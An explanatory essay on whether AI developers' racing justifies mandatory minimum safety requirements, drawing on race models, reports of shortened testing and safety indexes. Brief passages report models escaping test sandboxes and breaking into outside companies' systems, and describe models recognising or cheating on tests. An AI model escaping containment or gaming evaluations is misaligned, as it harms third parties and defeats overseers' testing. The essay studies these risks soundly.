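# Does competition among AI developers justify mandatory minimum safety requirements?

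## What is a minimum safety requirement, and why would a race bear on it?

A minimum safety requirement for artificial intelligence, or safety floor, is a level of safety that the law requires every developer it covers to meet. Most dangerous industries have similar requirements. An airline may not skip inspections to save money, and a carmaker may not sell a car whose brakes fail. Jonathan Tam reports in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that several bills in the United States Congress would impose mandatory requirements on the companies that build the most powerful AI models, though none had become law by November 2026.

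One argument for minimum safety requirements is that AI developers racing each other may test less and accept more risk than they would alone. Much of that risk falls on people who had no say in it. Whether this justifies a requirement depends on several separate claims and on what kind of rule its supporters propose.

### Frontier developers and their safety work

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. California's statute SB 53 defines the category by a threshold and covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The count includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. A developer with yearly revenue above $500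 million counts as "large", and the law's duties apply mainly to that group.

Safety work on such a model has several parts. Evaluators test whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Red teams act as attackers and try to get the model to do what the developer has trained it to refuse. Safeguards consist of that training and filters that block harmful requests. Security protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and keeps the model inside its test environment. Monitoring means watching what the model does during training and use. Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its makers intend. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies, monitoring of the model's full activity including its written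 reasoning, jailbreak testing by outsiders, and an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use.

All this takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company's newer monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the company said it would not bill customers for the monitoring. OpenAI therefore bears the cost.

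It also takes time, which may matter more in a race. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its newest models meant for release. The pause lasted two weeks, while engineers hardened the models' training systems. A larger training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*. OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would wait. Anthropic said at the time that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

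Three months later, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a model of its own by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The same report cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but one day's trading less than two weeks after a stock-market debut is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

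Developers can measure the time and resources they spend on safety much better than the safety they gain. A developer considering another month of testing knows how long it will take but can only guess at the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found real progress in training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but also that the effect of current measures on actual harm is often uncertain and varies with time and use. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives reasons to doubt tests in particular. Dangerous capabilities may emerge only after release, when users attach new tools to a model or retrain it, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

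### What makes a contest a race

A race is a contest in which a developer gains by reaching a capability or a market before its rivals, so time spent on safety puts it at a disadvantage. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that competitive pressure could lead companies to underinvest in safety. They saw this as a collective action problem, because every company might prefer that all of them take more care, but a company that does so alone falls behind. Allan Dafoe (2020) wrote in *AI Governance* that a high-stakes race makes all parties more willing to cut corners.

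Dafoe later defined "competitive pressure" more exactly, in reply to a critic of that essay. It is the amount that one more unit of investment in winning adds to a developer's chance of winning, with its rival's investment held fixed. If *p*(*x*, *y*) is the developer's chance of winning when it invests *x* and its rival invests *y*, the pressure on it is ∂*p*/∂*x*. The pressure is zero if chance alone decides the outcome, or if one side is so far ahead that effort makes no difference. It can be high when the two are close and investment reliably improves performance.

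Invented figures can illustrate the effect on safety. Suppose winning is worth $10 billion, and a developer could move ten researchers from safety to capabilities. In a close race, the move raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, which is worth $1 billion. If the developer were two years ahead, the move might raise its chance from 97 to 98 percent, which is worth $100 million. The researchers do the same safety work and protect the same people in both cases, but keeping them on that work costs the developer ten times as much in the close race.

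Races vary in intensity, and the number of competitors alone does not determine how intense a race is. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model of racing in which each firm gives a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter.

This kind of pressure lowers safety only where safety and winning compete for the same resources. Often they do not conflict. Buyers of child car seats look for safety and pay for it, and a business that wants an AI system to handle its accounts will not buy one that deletes them. Dafoe therefore suggests that, for this argument, "safety" should mean only the care that does not also help a developer win. Reputation can shrink that category. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those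 companies become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

### Who carries the risk

Suppose two takeaway restaurants on one street compete on delivery time, and their riders start to jump red lights. The restaurants get orders and the customers get hot food, but pedestrians are more likely to be injured. That risk is an externality, a harmful effect of an activity on people other than those who decide on it. Customers who dislike how the riders behave can order from somewhere else, but a pedestrian is a third party and can't put pressure on the restaurants by taking business away.

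A third party to an AI system is someone exposed to its risks who neither builds it nor chose to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for offensive hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations, Google's into three companies and Meta's into one. These incidents show that a developer's own testing can harm outsiders, but they do not show that competition caused the harm.

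The Centre for Future Generations cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as an example of competition affecting safety. It says engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that the car would seem overcautious compared with competitors' vehicles. If that is right, competition led to a decision that reduced safety for people outside the company.

Racers also impose externalities on each other. When one restaurant improves its chance of getting the order, it lowers the other's, so both spend more on speed than they would if they could agree to stop. Dafoe makes the same point about AI developers, and adds that a racer can rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up. But the racers chose to compete and stand to gain from it, and it is hard to see why the law should protect them from the ordinary downsides. The case for a minimum safety requirement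 therefore rests mainly on the danger to people outside the race, such as the pedestrian.

### Four kinds of rule

People who call for "AI regulation" may want different things. Suppose a developer, Northgate, is about to release a model called N4. The law could affect the release in four ways.

| Kind of rule | What the law fixes | Northgate's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | What a developer must publish or report | Publish its safety plan and all test results for N4, whatever they show |
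| Effort floor | What a developer must do | Test N4 for eight weeks and spend a tenth of the project's computing power on safety |
| Performance floor | What a developer must show about the model before using or releasing it | Show that experts get usable help with a biological weapon in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts |
| Pace limit | How fast capabilities, or the resources spent on them, may grow | Train N4 with no more than three times the computing power of last year's model |

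Now suppose the tests show that N4 gives usable help with a weapon in one attempt out of fifty. Under the disclosure duty, Northgate must publish the figure but may release the model. Under the effort floor, it may release the model once it has completed the required eight weeks and spent the required tenth. Only the performance floor blocks the release because of the test result. Under the pace limit, whether N4 is lawful depends only on whether Northgate trained it within the limit.

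A safety floor sets a minimum level of either effort or performance. A disclosure duty is not a safety floor, because it does not require any level of safety. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure duty, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped that requirement in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. A pace limit may make the world safer by restraining growth, but it is not a safety floor either, because it sets no minimum level of care.

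Actual proposals combine these types. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators who work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. He would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is a performance floor that also limits pace whenever safety falls behind.

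An effort floor is easier to write and check, since a regulator can count weeks and computing power, but it is also easier to satisfy without much benefit. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test their models before release, and that this does not give the tests or an audit of them any force. A performance floor addresses risk directly, but it requires a measurement of risk that a regulator can trust, and the doubts about testing apply fully to that measurement.

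### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case from competition to a safety floor runs as follows.

1. Racing lowers safety: developers in a close race take less care than the same developers would without rivals near them.
2. The added risk falls in large part on third parties, who did not choose it.
3. Those third parties have a claim against bearing it.
4. Voluntary commitments and liability do not remove it.
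5. A binding floor would remove much of it, at an acceptable cost.

If all five claims are true, the law should set minimum safety requirements. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true. The first is false if customers, recruits and investors reward care enough to offset the gain from speed. The second would be false if only developers and their paying customers bore the extra danger. Someone could accept both and still reject the third, arguing that everyone lives with risks from other people's activities, such as road traffic, and shares in the benefits.

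The fourth premise concerns the alternatives to mandatory requirements. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce as such, and liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Amodei, in passages that thezvi quotes, says that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and that liability alone will not ensure safety either. He knows the pressures firsthand, but the company he runs might already meet the rules he proposes while some of its rivals do not, so his word is not enough to establish the premise.

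As for the fifth, a minimum requirement can be ineffective, as when developers must run eight weeks of tests but nobody acts on the results. It can cause leakage, in which the regulated activity moves to places or firms that the rule does not cover. The harm it does by delaying benefits or driving out small competitors can also outweigh the risk it removes.

If the first premise is false, this argument fails, but uncompensated harm to others is still a reason for a minimum safety requirement. Suppose a developer with no rivals has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, nine-tenths of it to strangers who will never recover the money. The expected damage is $10 million, of which the developer expects to bear $1 million. A $3 million safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying for society as a whole, but the developer will not buy it if it counts only its own losses.

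If the safeguard also takes six weeks, a developer in a race loses ground to its rivals on top of spending the $3 million. Even a developer that cares about strangers and would gladly pay the money may decide that it cannot give up the time. A rule that binds every developer in the race changes that decision in a way that one company's good intentions cannot, because its rivals lose the six weeks too.

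## Why would a developer that values safety still cut it?

A developer that fears a disaster, and would take every precaution if it had no rivals, may still take fewer precautions in a race. Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts competitive underinvestment in safety among the familiar mechanisms. Models of AI races add the danger that the winner can cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the losers. These models specify the conditions under which a race makes a well-meaning developer less careful, but evidence of how far real developers behave this way has to come from experiments and the companies' records.

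### Two teams and one prize

The simplest of these models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal *AI and Society* published a version of it in 2016.

Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise ends in disaster. The only drawback of precautions for a team is that they lower its score, so a team with no rivals would choose total safety.

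A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. A company can have high enmity without hating its rivals, simply because it would lose its market. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model for firms, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster: coming first may not be worth much, and a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

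Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by skipping precautions. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, or (1 − *e*)*s* on average. It therefore gains by overtaking whenever

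*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can keep a safety level no higher than its lead divided by enmity. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' report, where the leader keeps total safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected value of 0.2. It gains nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win has the same expected value (half of 0.4). If enmity rises to 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

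The two teams can reach a 60 percent chance of disaster without either making a reckless decision. Suppose both start with total safety. The follower drops from 1 to 0.79, just enough to overtake. The leader drops to 0.98 and is ahead again, so the follower drops to 0.77, and so on. The follower has no reason to continue once the leader is at 0.4 and the follower is at 0.2. By then the leader's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4, and the follower's from 0.5 to 0.2. If the leader alone returned to total safety, the follower would win with a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 percent.

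The value of *e* also depends on how bad a disaster would be, because it compares losing the race with suffering a disaster. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by winning, nothing if its rival won, and would lose $10 billion in a disaster. Losing the race takes it halfway from the best outcome to the worst, so *e* is 0.5. If a disaster would cost it $90 billion, losing the race takes it only a tenth of the way, so *e* is 0.1. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 can then keep total safety. But a company cannot lose more than it has, and it may give little weight to harm it never has to pay for. If the disaster costs the world $90 billion and the company $10 billion, a company that counts only its own losses still has an *e* of 0.5.

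### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compare three situations that differ in how much the teams know.

In the first, no team knows even its own capability, because nobody knows how hard AI is to build. If one of *n* equally careful teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a 1/*n* chance of happening. The expected gain equals the expected loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety is inversely proportional to the number of teams. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case with μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

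| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is known, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the gap between the best two. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, that gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

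Knowing how close rivals are makes the problem worse, because a team that sees a rival just behind it can tell whether cutting safety would make a difference, while a team without that knowledge cannot. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to a situation in which nobody knows who is ahead. Frontier developers now release models within months of each other and publish the models' test scores, which is much closer to a situation in which every team knows where the others stand.

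The model leaves out a lot. It treats the race as a single decision with a definite finish, and assumes every precaution puts a developer at a disadvantage, so its percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. But it shows that a race can make developers less careful even if each of them would choose total safety if it had no rivals.

### Racing for something not worth winning

Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that success is always worth having. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) drop that assumption in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom".

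Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, AGI's expected value for each firm turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race for it.

That can be rational, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose winning is worth $40 billion, a catastrophe would cost each firm $100 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever builds the system. A firm with no rivals would expect to gain $28 billion (70 percent of $40 billion) and lose $30 billion, so it would not build the system. Now suppose a rival is already building it. If the firm stays out, it gains nothing and still expects to lose $30 billion. If it joins with an even chance of winning, it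 expects to gain $14 billion and lose $30 billion, and that net loss of $16 billion is smaller than the $30 billion it would expect to lose by staying out.

The firm would still join if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 35 percent, for an expected loss of $22 billion. It would stay out only if its entry made catastrophe much more likely. At 45 percent, for example, it would expect to lose $34 billion. These figures don't include losses to anyone outside the two firms.

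Askell and colleagues noticed the same possibility in 2019. A company might release a system it considers worse than no system at all if it thinks a rival's would be even worse.

This helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology and asking for regulation. In a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026), Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may want common rules because they would then have less need to sacrifice safety to keep up. Their motives could be less flattering, and the model does not rule that out.

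Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the firms put some of them into safety. Above the critical number of firms, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

In the invented example, each firm would stay out if it knew the other would. Some real executives describe their position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

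In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with that exchange and try to explain the difficulty. In their model, two firms each improve their technology until they choose to stop for good. A disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, and it becomes more likely as the leading technology advances. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, though its rival's progress may reduce those earnings. The danger continues until both have stopped.

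Each firm weighs the percentage gain in profit from a little more progress against the chance of disaster in the meantime. While the risk is low, the firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, the firm wants to stop if its rival also stops, but not otherwise.

Rivalry can lead firms to accept more risk before they stop improving their technology. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 even if the firm takes no customers from its rival. If customers also move to the better product, the rate can be 0.8 for two firms that are level. The firms may then continue until disasters arrive at a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.3.

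If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends at a limited level of technology. If there is a long delay before each firm finds out, the first to stop loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger remains. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain in this model. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Learning quickly that a rival has stopped can therefore help to end a race, even though Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability can make one more dangerous.

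### When a race leaves safety alone

Pharmaceutical companies also race to market, because the first effective drug for a disease can be very profitable. Testing takes years, yet they do not generally compete by testing less and less. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that drug companies lose more by selling unsafe products than AI companies do. Regulators, industry standards, courts and customers have together raised the minimum level of drug safety to one that most people accept.

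They also mention other possible explanations, such as that trying to get far ahead may be a poor strategy in technological races generally. But if their main explanation is right, the drug industry is a poor argument against minimum safety requirements, because competition there stays fairly safe partly due to the requirements already set by law.

A race may also be less intense because coming first is worth little. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and describe their own paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. They add that AI may be a race to stay ahead, with no finishing line. Even in such a race, a developer gains by hurrying when its rivals are close.

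In *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out how large the advantage of releasing first has to be for a firm to skip testing. In their model, two firms each have a new AI system that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or spend a period testing it. An early release also shows whether the system is safe, but the firm can withdraw an unsafe system only after it has done harm. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market later.

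This example applies their formulas to invented figures. A safe system that holds the whole market earns $1 billion per period. An unsafe one costs $10 billion in liability, which the two firms split if both have released their systems. There is a 10 percent chance that both systems are unsafe; otherwise, both are safe. Testing would find any fault. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps 65 percent of the market in the next period. Each firm's expected profit over the two periods is as follows.

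| | Its rival waits | Its rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| The firm waits and tests | $450 million | $315 million |
| The firm releases now | $485 million | $400 million |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested systems and make $400 million each, when they would have made $450 million each if both had waited to test. There is also a 10 percent chance that an unsafe system that a test would have caught reaches the public.

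If the first firm to release keeps only 55 percent of the market, neither firm has a reason to rush. If the rival waits, releasing first earns $395 million, less than the $450 million from waiting. If the rival rushes, waiting earns $405 million and rushing earns $400 million. At 60 percent, each firm does best by matching the other. Both may test, or both may rush because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

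They also find that firms are more likely to race when their systems are similar enough to share the same faults. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face an established competitor. But similarity can also make firms too cautious. If testing is unreliable, each may want the other to release first and find out whether the technology is dangerous. Sometimes neither releases its system, although the two would earn more if both did.

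Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large advantage from going first in AI. Users supply data that improve the system, a developer can use its best model to build the next one, and customers find it hard to leave a system that has learned their habits. They acknowledge other research suggesting that the data advantage may be weaker in some markets. The race may therefore be more intense for, say, an assistant that remembers years of a person's correspondence than for a model that a programmer can replace in an afternoon.

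The models differ on whether greater danger eventually makes firms stop. In Choi and colleagues' model, if a system is dangerous enough, neither firm releases it early, and competition makes no difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that a higher risk of existential catastrophe does not halt the race. One reason it gives is Growiec and Prettner's finding that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and so invest less in reducing it.

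Whether a developer cuts safety depends largely on whether it can avoid the harm by holding back. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm pays nothing if it doesn't release a product, so a higher risk of liability is a good reason to wait. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a catastrophe hurts the firm even if a rival caused it, so holding back offers much less protection. The first model fits a developer worried about being sued for a faulty product, while the second is closer to the situation of one worried that a rival's system will escape human control. Competition may therefore do less damage to ordinary product safety than to precautions against the worst disasters.

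### Customers and the "race to the top"

Customers can make safety profitable. If they and the company both know how safe a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it, so the company will invest in making it safer. Askell and colleagues accept this standard account from the economics of product safety, but they doubt that customers know enough about AI for this incentive to work well. Buyers of an advanced AI model, like airline passengers who cannot inspect the software that helps to fly the plane, have little way to judge its safety for themselves. They could wait to see which models fail, but everyone would be exposed to those failures in the meantime, and some may be irreversible.

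Customer demand protects other people only up to a point. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had faulty brakes. Drivers want good brakes for their own safety, and those brakes also protect pedestrians. A bank that insists on a reliable AI system likewise protects its depositors. But a model's refusal to help a stranger make a biological weapon benefits the bank much less, even if the bank approves of it. If the developer spends another six weeks working on that refusal, the bank may notice only the delay.

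Amodei's "Race to the Top" adds that recruits, like customers, put pressure on developers. Askell and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that companies care only about profit, but they do not believe this. They point out that people who work in technology have shown that they care how their products affect others.

The two-team model gives some idea of how much this could matter, although Armstrong and colleagues did not use it for this purpose. In their version, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If customers and recruits rewarded careful teams enough to offset half of that loss, the follower would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 percent. If the rewards offset the whole loss, the race would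 not lower safety.

That is a large effect, so the race to the top is more than public relations. But customers and recruits reward the safety measures they can see and care about. They can easily check whether a company has published a safety policy, but it is much harder for them to tell whether its testers spent long enough trying to get dangerous help out of a model or stopped early to meet a launch date.

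One company's caution might also give its rivals a strategic reason to be cautious, whatever their customers think. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. All the firms, including the first, can end up better off.

In the two-team example, suppose the leader irreversibly commits to total safety. The follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.8, and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster drops from 60 percent to about 20 percent. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff is still about 0.4 (half of 0.8). If its lead had been only 0.1, the commitment would have raised its expected payoff from 0.2 to about 0.45. But if the leader minds losing as much as a disaster, the commitment would only lower its expected payoff.

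The leader must also be unable to undo its commitment. Once the follower has settled just under 0.8, the leader could win by lowering its own safety from 1 to 0.98. The leader's expected payoff would rise from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the follower would have an incentive to start cutting safety again.

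## Has competition in fact made developers less careful?

People who say that competition has already made AI developers less careful often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that developers do less safety work than they did, that competition is the reason, and that people outside the companies are in more danger as a result.

Suppose a bakery used to spend an hour a day checking its bread for metal fragments and now spends five minutes. The checks may be as good as before because the bakery bought a better detector. If they are worse, competition may not be the reason, since the owner may have wanted to go home early and the town may have no other bakery. And if new machinery no longer sheds metal, customers are no worse off even if the checks are worse.

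### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week with newer models, the latest of which was o3, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

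The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had promised to test whether people could misuse its models, for example to develop biological weapons. These tests require a custom dataset, fine-tuning and outside experts, and the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that the company then continued to change.

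OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* supports the claim about checkpoints for one earlier model. It reports that red teaming and two persuasion tests used a near-final version, and that every other evaluation used the version OpenAI launched.

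The point about automation is fair for some tests. Ten people each trying 20 attacks a day would make 24,000 attempts in 120 working days, and a program might make as many overnight. But a program can't do much to speed up biologists' work preparing a dataset or judging whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. If OpenAI skipped that slower work, as the Financial Times' sources said, automation doesn't make up for it. The Financial Times report is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI did less of some important safety work, though its sources are unnamed insiders.

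It is weaker evidence about the cause. In The Decoder's summary, sources say that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. But Windows Central quotes a person who knew about the tests of o3 as saying that the company wanted the technology out faster because there was more demand for it.

A company with no rivals would also want to meet demand. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month. Delaying its release by a month would cost a monopolist up to $100 million. If the developer has a rival, and a tenth of its customers sign with that rival during the delay and stay for two years, it loses another $240 million. Competition adds to the haste in this example, but some haste would exist without it, and the reports about OpenAI don't show how much of that company's haste came from competition.

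Outside testers have also had little time. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. In July 2026, some testers said they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers often shared a single connection to the model they were testing and soon reached its usage limit.

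Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access, which would be true even if a developer had no competitors. OpenAI says in its account of external testing that it has given some outsiders deeper access than customers get, including models with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. Some testers may therefore see more of a model than they once did but have less time to study it.

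The same amount of testing may also reveal less than it used to. Chan said models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) complicates the claim that safety work "fell". It finds that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing, but more slowly than deployment. If a developer doubles its testing staff while the number of dangerous abilities in its models quadruples, it does more safety work than before but has half as many testers for each ability.

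### Models without safety reports

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card (or model card), a report of the tests it ran and the dangers it found. In 2023 several developers promised the White House that they would publish such reports for every major release that advanced the state of the art. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that Google had published no card for it by 9 April. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published one later that month.

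OpenAI published its safety report for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after launching it. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, its most advanced model, without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

Developers can test a model without publishing a report. If Google and Hendrycks were right, the developers had done at least some of the safety work and kept the results to themselves. Outsiders couldn't judge the quality of the tests, which is a serious problem, but that doesn't show that developers ran fewer of them.

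Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies that could not keep such basic promises were releasing models too quickly in their rush to dominate the field. That is plausible, since a developer that releases first and reports later gains some weeks on its rivals. But the change of administration in Washington could also explain the late reports, because the new administration had promised lighter regulation and companies had less to fear from breaking promises made to the previous one.

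The record since then doesn't fit a steady decline. In October 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Argon with what Zvi called a "robust safety report" in *AI #190*. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was out by 19 November. There is no sign that competition had eased by then. The law may partly explain this, because five American developers published or expanded their safety frameworks as European and American compliance deadlines approached, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

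### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its Index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, released in July, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

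| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies have lower grades than in the winter, and only Meta has a higher one. Some of this could come from small changes in method rather than a decline in safety work. Since the winter, the institute has added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, to the area it calls "current harms". If these lowered OpenAI's grade in that area by a third of a letter, its overall score would fall by 0.05. OpenAI is 0.02 short of a C+, so that would be enough to explain its lower overall grade. The panel also gained a member, and xAI didn't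 answer the survey this time.

The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it relies on what companies choose to disclose, so it has difficulty telling a secretive company from a careless one and can't check whether companies' statements are true. It has little information on, for example, how much they spend to protect model weights. The low grades are good evidence that the nine projects fall short of what these experts want, but poor evidence of how much each company's safety work changed from last year to this year.

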